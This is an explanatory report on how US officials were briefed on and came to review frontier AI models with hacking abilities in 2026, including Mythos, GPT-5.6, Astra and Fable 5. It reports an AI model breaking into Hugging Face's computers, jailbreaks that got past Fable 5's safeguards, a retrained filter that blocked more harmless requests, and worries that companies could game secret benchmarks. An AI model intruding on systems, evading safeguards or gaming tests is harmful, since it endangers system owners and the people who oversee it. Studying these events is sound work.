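By Anthropic's account, the early briefings gave officials notice of what Mythos could do in attack and defense, the risks it posed and how the company was managing them. No source describes a demonstration of the model finding a flaw, though officials may have seen one.

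### The banks and the agencies

The most visible early response came from the Treasury. On 7 April, the day of the limited release, Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell met the heads of large banks at the Treasury's headquarters. The chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs were invited, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). JPMorgan's Jamie Dimon could not attend. The organizers wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were protecting their systems.

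Private contacts probably led to this meeting, since Bessent had discussed the subject with Amodei and the other executives a week earlier. RTÉ also cites a source who said Anthropic had briefed "key industry stakeholders" before the release, so some of the bankers may have already heard the warning. The Treasury arranged the meeting at short notice, which was easier because many of the executives were in Washington for a gathering of their trade group.

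Officials also encouraged several banks to try using Mythos to find flaws in their own systems, Cyber Daily reported, citing Bloomberg. This is awkward because the developer gains customers from its own warning. Officials who accept that the model is dangerous have good reason to recommend it, since the same abilities help defenders.

Government agencies came to the same conclusion about their own systems. Semafor's *US Treasury seeks access to Anthropic's Mythos model* reported that the Treasury wanted to use the model to look for vulnerabilities. So many agencies asked whether they were allowed to use it that the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how agencies carry out the president's policies, emailed them to say it was looking into the matter. In April, the NSA was already using the model, although its parent department had blacklisted Anthropic. CISA had received a briefing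 but no access.

By the end of the month the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies get around the supply-chain designation. Axios' *White House workshops plan to bring back Anthropic* (2026) quotes one source describing this as a way to "save face and bring em back in". The private briefings can't fully explain the change, because Anthropic's public announcement would have interested these agencies anyway.

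### Clark's argument and the charge of "fear tactics"

Clark defended the briefings by arguing that private companies now build systems that affect national security, so the government had to know about them. He said the two sides needed new ways of working together, and he did not want a "narrow contracting dispute" to get in the way. At the same conference, he said that Mythos was "not a special model" and that other companies would have similar ones within months. Boak and O'Brien (2026), in *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO*, quote him as expecting Chinese models with the same abilities that anyone could download a year to a year and a half after that.

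If he was right about the timing, officials had little time to get banks, hospitals and utilities to fix their software, so early notice was valuable. His argument shows that officials need to know about a model like Mythos, but it is a weaker defense of relying on a company's own account, because officials could also test the model themselves.

An unnamed administration official took a more cynical view in Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*, accusing Anthropic of "fear tactics" in its warnings about AI-assisted attacks. The official said the company was using the model to "find friendly ears in the government", and succeeding, but also thought the government had a responsibility to evaluate every model to see how far the technology had advanced. So the official agreed with Clark that the government should know about Mythos, but objected to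 how, and perhaps why, Anthropic was telling it.

The charge could mean that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. The evidence is mostly against this:

- Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 271 flaws that it had found with the model's help. Its chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, compared Mythos to an elite security engineer.
- The UK AI Security Institute found that Mythos succeeded 73 percent of the time on difficult hacking tasks that no AI could complete until the previous year. The institute cautioned that its test systems lacked the active defenses that many real ones have.
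- David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who has often accused Anthropic of scaremongering, said that this time the risk was "more on the real side".

Skeptics were partly right to question how new the danger was. AISLE, an AI security company, showed that freely available models could detect several of the flaws that Anthropic had publicized. But AISLE gave those models the relevant pieces of code, while Mythos had searched whole programs. Spencer Whitman of Gray Swan, another security company, told Nolan that the hard part was finding weak points among millions of lines of code and proving that an attacker could use them. None of these tests could confirm the broader warning that large-scale attacks had become much more likely in 2026, because that likelihood also depends on who gets such models and how quickly defenders respond.

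The other possible meaning, which is harder to dismiss, is that Anthropic used a real danger to repair its relations with the government. In February Trump had written that his administration would "not do business with them again!" On 21 April, four days after Amodei's visit, he said there had been "some very good talks" and that the company was "shaping up". Axios' *Anthropic's peace talks* (2026) reports that Anthropic had also hired consultants with ties to Trump's circle. Mythos gave Amodei something to discuss with Wiles besides the lawsuit, and gave agencies a reason to want the dispute settled.

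That meant officials could not treat Anthropic as a disinterested adviser, but it doesn't make the warnings dishonest, since an accurate warning about a useful model would have had much the same effect. Anthropic's critics in the industry were not disinterested either. Altman said that week that Anthropic was engaging in "fear-based marketing", while OpenAI was demonstrating its own cybersecurity model to federal staff. The Washington Post, citing a person familiar with the events, reported that OpenAI also briefed officials at the White House and on Capitol Hill on 23 April.

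### From a warning to a say over release

Officials soon wanted some control over who could use Mythos. On 10 April Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said on Fox News that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release until officials had "figured everything out". Anthropic had presented the restriction as its own choice, and wrote in the Glasswing announcement that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. The leaked draft supports the company's account, because Anthropic was already planning a limited rollout in March. Anthropic may still have given officials some assurance, but Hassett's remark is the only evidence.

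A clearer conflict arose at the end of April, when Anthropic proposed widening access from about 50 organizations to 120. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* recounts that an unnamed official told the Wall Street Journal the White House opposed this. The official said that more users meant a greater risk of misuse, and that Anthropic might not have enough computing power to serve them without slowing the service to government users such as the NSA. Anthropic denied that it was short of computing power, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at the company.

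The first reason was Anthropic's own warning, applied to its expansion plans, and the second was to protect the government's access as more organizations joined. Anthropic also had a safety argument for expanding, because organizations without access had to wait to find flaws in their own systems while Anthropic's rivals built similar models. No licensing law allowed officials to refuse permission, and Ramkumar and colleagues write only that officials "asked" the company to hold off.

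The request seems to have had an effect. Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026) reports that the administration later approved a list of 111 organizations. On 2 June Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organizations. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says this followed several weeks of work with the government, existing partners and others. The cooperation did not last. Later that month the Commerce Department put export controls on two newer Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

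Mythos also changed how the administration thought about reviewing models before release. In February 2025 Vance had told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. In early May 2026 the New York Times reported that officials were discussing a working group on oversight and a formal government review of new models. That week Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI early access to their new models. Hassett compared the expected process to drug approval, which angered some of the administration's allies in the industry.

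Dean Ball, who helped write the White House's AI plan, told The Hill that some officials were realizing that AI progress had not leveled off, though they had predicted the summer before that it would. "The administration was not prepared to deal with this," he said. The effect of the briefings is difficult to separate from that of the public announcement and the independent tests, because all of them came within a few weeks. The call between Vance and the executives is the best sign that private warnings mattered, because it took place before the release, but the leak had already made the main claims public.

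Officials disagreed about what to do next. Sacks said people were treating Mythos "like some existential threat", but he did not think it was one, so long as everyone used such tools to improve their security. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* describes a fight among the Commerce Department, the intelligence agencies and officials who wanted to leave the industry alone. Trump abandoned one executive order at the last minute, and announcements about CAISI's testing disappeared from NIST's website. Trump signed the voluntary-review order on 2 June, the day Anthropic announced its expansion.

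## How previews became part of release decisions: GPT-5.6 and Astra

About 50 organizations already had Mythos when the White House opposed wider access to it in April 2026. Officials stepped in earlier with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in June, previewing the model and then asking the company to limit its launch. OpenAI agreed. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. Such a briefing can change whether, when and to whom a company releases a model, even if the company meant only to inform officials.

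### What the June 2026 executive order asks for

The White House's 2 June order gave agencies until 1 August to produce a secret test for AI models and a voluntary process for giving the government access to them. The Treasury, the Defense Department (acting through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (acting through CISA) share the lead. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, has only a consulting role.

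The test is a "classified benchmarking process" that measures how good a model is at hacking and related work. The agencies set a threshold, and a model that reaches it becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model qualifies after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), points out that this puts an intelligence agency in charge instead of a civilian body such as NIST. The threshold concerns only cyber capabilities, so a model that was unusually helpful for making biological weapons but poor at hacking would not be covered.

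Under the voluntary process, a developer can do three things:

- It can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered.
- It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
- It can work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

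The order places the 30 days before the release to trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as a period before public release. The order sets no limit on how long the partners then have exclusive access, so the public could wait much longer than 30 days. It also doesn't specify who decides if the developer and the government disagree about a partner.

The order states that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore gain no new power to block a release, but they keep any power that other laws give them. Under a standard clause at the end, the order also creates no rights enforceable against the government in court. So if officials kept a model for 40 days, or rejected a partner without giving a reason, the developer could not sue them for breaking the order.

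The 30 days were a compromise. A May draft allowed up to 90, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump canceled the signing of an earlier version on 21 May. According to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*, he told reporters he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders had reportedly called him beforehand, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*. The signed text is close to what some officials wanted in early May, when Axios reported that they were pushing for first access to new models without the power to block them.

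### GPT-5.6

OpenAI wanted to release GPT-5.6 while the agencies were still designing the process, so the two sides had to improvise. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), published on 26 June, confirms that the company had shown the government "our plans and the models' capabilities" before the launch. Axios' source says OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before 12 June, when the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's newest models. The date and form of the preview are unknown. It could have been a demonstration, test results or a chance for officials to use the model.

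The same source said the government intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's own results broadly support that description. Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of how well a model can exploit security flaws, while generating about a third as much text. In tests on the code of the Chrome and Firefox browsers, Sol found flaws and some of the building blocks of an attack, but it did not build a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI rated it below "Critical", the highest level on the company's scale of cyber risk.

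The White House's cyber and science policy offices asked OpenAI to limit the release, according to Axios. Altman told OpenAI's staff about the request on Wednesday 24 June, and Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati made it public the next day in *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model*.

Altman also spoke with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 24 June. According to Axios, Lutnick wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout now requires US government approval on a customer-by-customer basis*, relaying The Information, makes the call sound more like a threat. It reports that Lutnick warned Altman not to go ahead without sign-off from more agencies, even though OpenAI had already shared its plan for a limited release with senior officials. This suggests that the limited release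 was not Lutnick's idea and that the purpose of the call was to add a condition. The condition is hard to reconcile with an order issued three weeks earlier that disclaimed any preclearance requirement. It also gave Lutnick a much larger part in the release than the order had given his department.

#### Who could use it first

OpenAI gave a small group of partners access to GPT-5.6 on 26 June. The Stack's *OpenAI releases "our strongest model yet"* cites a Bloomberg report that 20 of them had access through Amazon's cloud service.

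Accounts differ on how much say officials had over the list. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that Altman told staff in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". OpenAI's public announcement is milder and describes partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the company told reporters it shared names and the government gave feedback. Approval implies a veto, but OpenAI could have shared the names merely as a courtesy. Officials probably had a veto in practice, because OpenAI still needed their cooperation for the general release and had little reason to annoy them over one customer.

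OpenAI complied but objected publicly. It wrote that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users who needed them, including people who defend computer systems. The company said it had accepted the limits as the best way to reach a wider release within weeks.

#### The general release

CAISI tested the model further during the preview, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer its questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light". OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available on 9 July, 13 days after the limited launch.

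The White House disputed that it had approved anything. "No such permission is required or granted," an official said in a statement to Axios (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026), adding that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". But *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.* (Smillie, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had received a green light. Each side had a reason to prefer its version, since the White House would have had trouble explaining the legal basis for an approval and OpenAI could reassure customers by mentioning one. Most likely nobody issued a formal permission, and OpenAI waited until officials said they had no more objections.

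Altman told CNBC on 9 July that OpenAI had made "many changes" during a "collaborative back and forth" with top officials, including Lutnick and Bessent. He did not describe the changes, which could have been stronger safeguards, a different list of partners or new rules about who could use the model for security work. The 13-day delay was well worth it if government testers found weaknesses that OpenAI then fixed, but the public gained much less if the changes mostly concerned the order in which customers got access.

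Altman was fairly positive about the experience. He called the government's technical capabilities "impressive", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), and approved of government testing as long as the process was "understandable, fair and quick". However, having a more powerful model on the way limited how freely he could criticize the government.

### The July briefings on Astra

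Less than three weeks later, Altman planned to brief officials on that model. A person familiar with his plans told Semafor that he would meet administration officials, including Bessent and Lutnick, on 29 and 30 July. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global affairs chief, had told reporters that he expected Altman to meet lawmakers too.

The Next Web's *What OpenAI will show the White House this week* (2026), drawing on Axios, describes a planned presentation centered on a model that had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem open for 80 years. Altman also planned to promote teams of AI agents that carry out business tasks together, and a measure of AI's economic value that he called "knowledge per dollar". The article says the model that disproved the conjecture had also broken into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but does not make clear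 whether Altman meant to raise this himself.

Neither article names the model, but it was probably Astra, OpenAI's next flagship. Both articles came out before the meetings, so they are evidence of OpenAI's plans, not of what officials saw. The Next Web writes that Altman would push for "speedy approval", which may be the journalist's phrase. If OpenAI was seeking approval, it was treating the review as a form of permission, even though the White House had denied three weeks earlier that any such permission existed.

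The meetings fell in the last week before the agencies' deadline. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already commented on a draft of the review process. So Altman was going to show a model to some of the officials writing the rules for reviewing it, while OpenAI was advising them on those rules.

### A finished but unpublished framework

On 3 August a White House official said the framework had been completed by the deadline. The order makes the test and the threshold secret but not the framework. Still, the official told Axios that the framework being unclassified didn't mean the administration would "broadcast" it to everyone (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The next day officials went through the framework with staff from invited companies. Three sources told Axios that the White House did not plan to publish it (*White House plans to keep AI framework under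 wraps*, 2026).

Outsiders therefore know the contents only from people who attended these meetings or heard about them. The right-hand column below follows Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026).

| | Executive order | Framework, according to unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those that reach a classified threshold for cyber capability | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, neither clearly defined |
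| Open models | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| Who carries out the review | The NSA director decides which models are covered | Officials from several offices |
| Version of the model | Developers can ask about models "under development" | Preferably one as close as possible to the public release |
| Security during the review | "Appropriate" protections | High-security storage, limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses the model |
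| Trusted partners | The developer and the government choose them together | Still unclear, including whether foreign governments qualify |

The phrase "national security risks" is broader than the order's "advanced cyber capabilities". It could let officials review models for other dangers, such as help with biological weapons, or it could just be a source's loose summary. The preference for nearly finished models means that testers get something close to what the public will use, but any serious problem they find will disrupt a launch the company has already planned.

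*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also cites three people familiar with the policy who said the review would not apply to open models, which anyone can download and run. These were still less capable than the best American closed models, which is a reason to leave them out for now. But a developer can't recall an open model once people have copied it, so checking one before release is more valuable than checking a closed model. On 4 August, officials told companies they were considering extending the review to open models, according to *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026).

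Secrecy is much easier to justify for the tests than for the rest of the framework. AI startup founder Siméon Campos told Axios that AI companies could try to "game" the benchmarks used to regulate them (*AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*). A company that doesn't know the questions can't train a model to pass, or to score just below the threshold. That risk doesn't justify hiding how long a review takes or who takes part in it. In September, more than two dozen organizations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. They wrote that the government has a "fundamental responsibility" to share how the review works (quoted in Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). CBS News reported on 10 September that the White House still had not released the framework.

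Secrecy can also discourage companies from joining a voluntary scheme. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports industry concern that companies left out of the briefings may not volunteer for a review they know too little about. Officials had told the invited companies that the administration would hold a public event to promote the framework.

### The review and release of Astra

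Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at its Critical level. OpenAI's *Safety overview* says that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. GPT-5.6 had fallen short of this in its browser tests.

OpenAI slowed the release to add safety testing once it realized that Astra might reach this level. In August OpenAI announced that it was pausing internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, and that government agencies and some AI safety organizations would test the model. It cited its own safety policy as the reason. OpenAI had been open about the government's request over GPT-5.6, so the fact that it mentioned no such request for Astra is some evidence that the delay was its own decision.

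On 2 September, at a meeting of technology ministers in North Carolina, Altman confirmed to Axios that the administration had reviewed Astra. He called the review "a productive process". The interview does not include the review's start date, its findings or any changes OpenAI made as a result.

OpenAI released Astra the next day. Members of its Daybreak Access program got the model first, and paying ChatGPT customers and developers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. The most advanced hacking abilities remained limited to a smaller group of testers, as OpenAI's *Path to Astra* had announced.

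Astra was more dangerous than GPT-5.6, yet ordinary customers had a shorter wait after its launch, probably because officials checked it beforehand this time. The release came 36 days after Altman's first planned meeting in July, which is long enough for the full 30-day review. OpenAI had also removed much of the risk from the general release by holding back the strongest cyber capabilities. Altman had predicted in July that the next review would be "much smoother", and from the outside, it seems to have been. But the public knows even less about the Astra review than about the talks over GPT-5.6, because no open disagreement brought out the details.

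### How voluntary the process is

Anthropic's experience in June best shows what can happen when officials are unhappy with a release. On 9 June the company released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with added safeguards. A person close to Anthropic said the company had tested the model with the government beforehand and received approval, Dawn reported.

On 12 June Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to let foreign nationals anywhere in the world use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a license from his department. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's account of the letter, reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. The order did not cover American users, but Anthropic took the models offline altogether. Roytburg and Nolan write that it had no other choice.

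Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of new technologies that matter to national security. Officials could therefore force a model off the market without a new AI law. The licensing clause in Trump's order did not stop them, because their power came from an act of Congress.

The two sides disagreed about how serious it was that a technique could get security work out of the model. According to Techopedia, Anthropic argued that the work was routine defensive research and that researchers could get the same results from older models, including a Chinese one. The administration blamed the company's "recklessness", according to the headline of Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after Anthropic retrained a filter and CAISI confirmed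 that it blocked the technique in more than 99 percent of attempts.

This discouraged other companies, because taking part in a government test had not protected Anthropic. Only 12 days after Lutnick's letter, OpenAI told its staff about the request to limit GPT-5.6. A company in that position had to consider that if it refused, it might lose foreign customers, and perhaps the whole product for a few weeks. The Pentagon had also already declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a different dispute. A former Trump administration official told Fox Business that the president would force changes on a company that was slow to address problems.

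Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls the result a system of "soft compliance". She argues that once the White House decides a model is a security risk, the company cannot realistically refuse. The Chinese business outlet Yicai reports her remarks in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026).

Companies also have reasons to volunteer that are unrelated to threats. They get expert testing, including from people with access to classified information about hackers, and they can tell customers that the government has examined the model. OpenAI describes its GPT-5.6 decision as voluntary. None of the companies in these cases flatly refused a request, so the consequences of refusing can still only be inferred. "Voluntary" accurately describes the order, but it understates the pressure on a company with one of the most capable models. Companies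 with weaker models probably have a freer choice, since the framework seems unlikely to cover them.

Some critics think an informal system is worse than a formal one. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Fortune that the government was turning existing powers into a "backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, complained that the system had no consistent rules and no firm limits on state power. A licensing law would normally set out criteria and let companies appeal, whereas OpenAI could only negotiate. A lawyer at the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, called the intervention a "power grab" in The National (2026). The informal approach is faster, though, because officials can drop a request in days without changing any regulation.

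### Whether the limits slow American companies

Sacks opposed the restrictions soon after the GPT-5.6 request became public. He wrote on X that Trump had been right a year earlier to treat AI as a global race that America would win by favoring innovation. "We deviate from that strategy at our peril," he added. Others gave Axios more specific objections. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, said that AI had progressed quickly because companies kept overtaking one another, and that limits on releases would interrupt this. The investor Paul Kedrosky expected AI companies to lose value if the government could hold up their best products. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, supports clear regulation but said it was hard to build with "a moving target".

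The time lost so far has been short. GPT-5.6 reached the public 13 days after its limited launch, and Fable 5 was unavailable for about 19 days. Companies have chosen longer delays for safety reasons. Unpredictability is probably the bigger problem, because a company can't promise customers a release date if it can't estimate how long a review will take. Anthropic's case was worse than a slow review because the government acted when customers were already using the model.

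Chinese competition strengthens the objection in one respect. According to Axios, two security evaluations had found that Chinese systems had caught up with the best American models on cybersecurity. If so, limiting GPT-5.6 did little to hinder foreign hackers, who had alternatives, but made American defenders wait for a useful tool. A short limit is easier to justify when a model is clearly ahead, because defenders can then fix flaws before attackers have anything comparable.

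A State Department representative told The National that American dominance in technology and the protection of critical technologies were "not mutually exclusive". Axios' source denied that the government was taking a heavier hand in general, and said it wanted to be sure that companies had adequate safeguards for models this powerful. Both explained why officials wanted limits, but neither addressed the complaint from Pincus and other investors that companies could not know the rules in advance. The White House could have answered that complaint by publishing the framework in August.

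## What officials can learn from a demonstration

An official who watches a model complete a task learns that the model can do it at least once, with the instructions and equipment that the presenter gave it. Even one success may change the mind of someone who doubts that AI can find unknown flaws in well-protected software, provided that an expert confirms the flaw is real.

Officials may have to decide whether a hospital can rely on a model, whether a criminal could get past its safeguards, or whether it is more dangerous than models already available. The answers depend on how often the model succeeds and fails across many tasks, and how it compares with other models. A presenter who chooses the tasks and the number of attempts in a demonstration can leave these questions unanswered without saying anything false.

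### The best of ten tries

Suppose a hypothetical model succeeds at a hacking task 20 percent of the time, and the presenter runs it ten times before the meeting and shows officials only the best result. Each try has an 80 percent chance of failing, so the chance that all ten fail is 0.8^10, or about 11 percent. That leaves about an 89 percent chance of having at least one success to show. On average eight of the ten tries fail, but the officials don't see those failures.

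| Success rate on a single try | Chance of at least one success in ten tries |
|---|---|
| 1% | 10% |
| 5% | 40% |
| 20% | 89% |
| 50% | 99.9% |
| 90% | Almost 100% |

When a presenter shows only the best of ten attempts, a weak model is hard to tell from a strong one. A model with a 90 percent success rate would almost certainly succeed at least once in ten attempts, but a model with a 20 percent rate usually would too. A single unrehearsed attempt, run live, is much better evidence because a success would be four and a half times as likely from the stronger model.

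The calculation assumes that the tries are independent, so that each has a 20 percent chance whatever happened in the others. Real attempts may not be independent. If the model always solves a fifth of the tasks and never solves the rest, repeating a failed task won't help, but the presenter can pick a task that works. Officials would find this harder to notice than repeated tries, because they could watch the whole attempt live and still see only what the model is good at.

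Presenters can reduce the problem by disclosing how they selected the results. OpenAI did so on its DALL-E web page in 2021 by giving the number of images it had chosen from. There is no such figure for the Einstein report that the company showed in Washington in January 2025.

The best of ten attempts can also be the right thing to measure, because a hacker can try ten times and discard the failures. If attempts take little time and money and the hacker can tell which one worked, the 89 percent figure describes the danger better than the 20 percent figure. The 20 percent figure matters more to a hospital that wants the model to repair its software, especially if its staff can't easily check the repairs. Officials considering both attack and defense need both figures.

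### Five demonstrations without a failure

Suppose an official sees five demonstrations and the model succeeds every time. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, the model's true failure rate could still be as high as about 45 percent. This limit is the failure rate *f* at which five successes in a row would happen only 5 percent of the time, so (1 − *f*)^5 = 0.05 and *f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or about 0.45.

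The 45 percent is only an upper limit, and the model may fail very rarely, but five demonstrations can't establish that. An official would need to see 59 successes in a row to bring the limit below 5 percent, and 299 to bring it below 1 percent. That is too many for a meeting, but testers can automate them. Even so, the American hacking test of o1 had 40 challenges, so a perfect score would have left a limit of about 7 percent.

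This calculation also assumes independent tries with the same failure rate. Five versions of one task are less informative than five tasks drawn at random from the work the model will do. If the presenter has left out failed runs, the true failure rate could be higher than 45 percent.

Demonstrations are least useful for judging claims about safety. A single success can prove that a model is able to do something, but no demonstration can prove that it never helps a hacker, because that is a claim about every request anyone might make. Watching the model refuse five harmful requests is weak evidence when millions of people will use it and some will search for a request that gets through.

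Even long testing may not show how strong a model's safeguards are, and it matters who does the testing. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it reported that outsiders competing for rewards had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a "universal jailbreak", a technique that gets around a model's safeguards for a wide range of harmful tasks. It also reported that the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief initial test. An official who heard only about the 1,000 hours would have thought the safeguards stronger than one who heard both results.

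Even officials who run the model themselves can't learn from it how many attempts preceded a demonstration, what went wrong during training, who already has access or when the company plans to release it. They need documents or honest answers for that. The events of June and July 2026 show how important this information can be.

### Fable 5: no objection, then a shutdown

Fable 5 was the public version of Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* cites a source close to Anthropic who said that the company had notified the government several times about the 9 June release and that the government did not object.

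The government received notice of the model and also helped test it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that the US government, the British institute, private organizations and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards before the launch. Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* relays reports that the Commerce Department and CAISI tested the model, and that Anthropic was "not told not to deploy". It is unclear how many of the hours were the government's, or which senior officials saw the results.

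The lack of an objection is hard to interpret. Officials may have been satisfied with the safeguards, been undecided, or thought that the new executive order gave them no power to object. Several sources told Fox Business that the government had made clear to Anthropic that this release would be the first test case for the order. If so, officials were probably judging how the company would respond to a problem as well as how safe the model was.

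Within two days, on the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon told officials that its researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, personally called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by SiliconANGLE (2026). Transformer reported instead that Jassy mentioned the findings on a call that was already scheduled, and that officials then asked Amazon to speak to Bessent. Axios reported that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate.

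Anthropic received the order barring foreign nationals from both models at 5:21 on Friday afternoon, and all users had lost access by about 10 p.m. According to Transformer, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick replied "That's the point" when Amodei told him the controls meant the company couldn't make the model available.

#### Two accounts of the same Friday

Officials told Politico that the controls were a last resort after hours of asking Anthropic to work with them, according to Fortune (2026). They also said Bessent had told Amodei on one call that he was making a bad decision. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, wrote on X that the White House had asked Amodei to fix Fable 5 or withdraw it, and that Amodei had declined. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) quotes a source familiar with the administration's thinking who described the company's initial position as "no, we're not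 going to do anything."

Anthropic's side disputes this. A company source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. Another source close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic never refused to fix anything. Anthropic said publicly that the government had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness.

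The accounts can be partly reconciled. Anthropic could have been willing to repair the safeguards but unwilling to withdraw a product within 90 minutes over a weakness it considered minor. Officials who thought the danger was urgent could have taken that as a refusal to act. The accounts still conflict on when the conversation began, since an administration official said the two sides had been talking for hours early on Friday.

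They also disagreed about the evidence. Officials saw Amazon's findings as "proof" of a security problem, according to Politico reporting relayed by IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company later tried the most serious item in Amazon's report on eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, and all eight matched Fable 5. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it.

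Amazon's report had the same limits as a demonstration. It proved that someone could get past the safeguards at least once. Officials also needed a comparison with other models to know whether the result gave an attacker anything new. Alarming examples can mislead officials just as impressive ones can, and these officials restricted the models within about a day of hearing from Amazon.

The weakness may not have been the only reason for the export limits. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said officials also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. A couple of weeks earlier, the White House had threatened export controls after learning that a foreign company it considered tied to the Chinese Communist Party could use the model. A source close to Anthropic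 said the company had revoked that access without needing a threat. If these suspicions influenced the decision, better evidence about the safeguards might not have prevented it.

#### The partial clearance

The government lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that its work with the government had "yielded significant progress" and that "certain trusted partners" could have Mythos 5 again, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*, citing Semafor, reports that the partners included more than 100 American companies and government agencies. The letter did not change the restrictions on Fable 5.

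The model with fewer safeguards became available again first. This was reasonable because the government knew who the partners were, while anyone could sign up for Fable 5 and look for weaknesses in it. Officials removed the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had retrained its filter, though the retrained filter blocked more harmless requests during routine programming.

Lutnick wrote on X that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's specialists thought highly of safeguards that its political leaders had considered inadequate. More testing before the launch might not have helped,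 because the two sides had never agreed how serious a weakness must be before a model is taken off the market.

Anthropic has since proposed a scale for this, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale rates a technique on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it needs, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on at least the first measure. Officials might have disagreed, but with an agreed scale, the argument on 12 June could have been about the score rather than whether the company was taking them seriously.

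### The Hugging Face break-in: what officials heard in July

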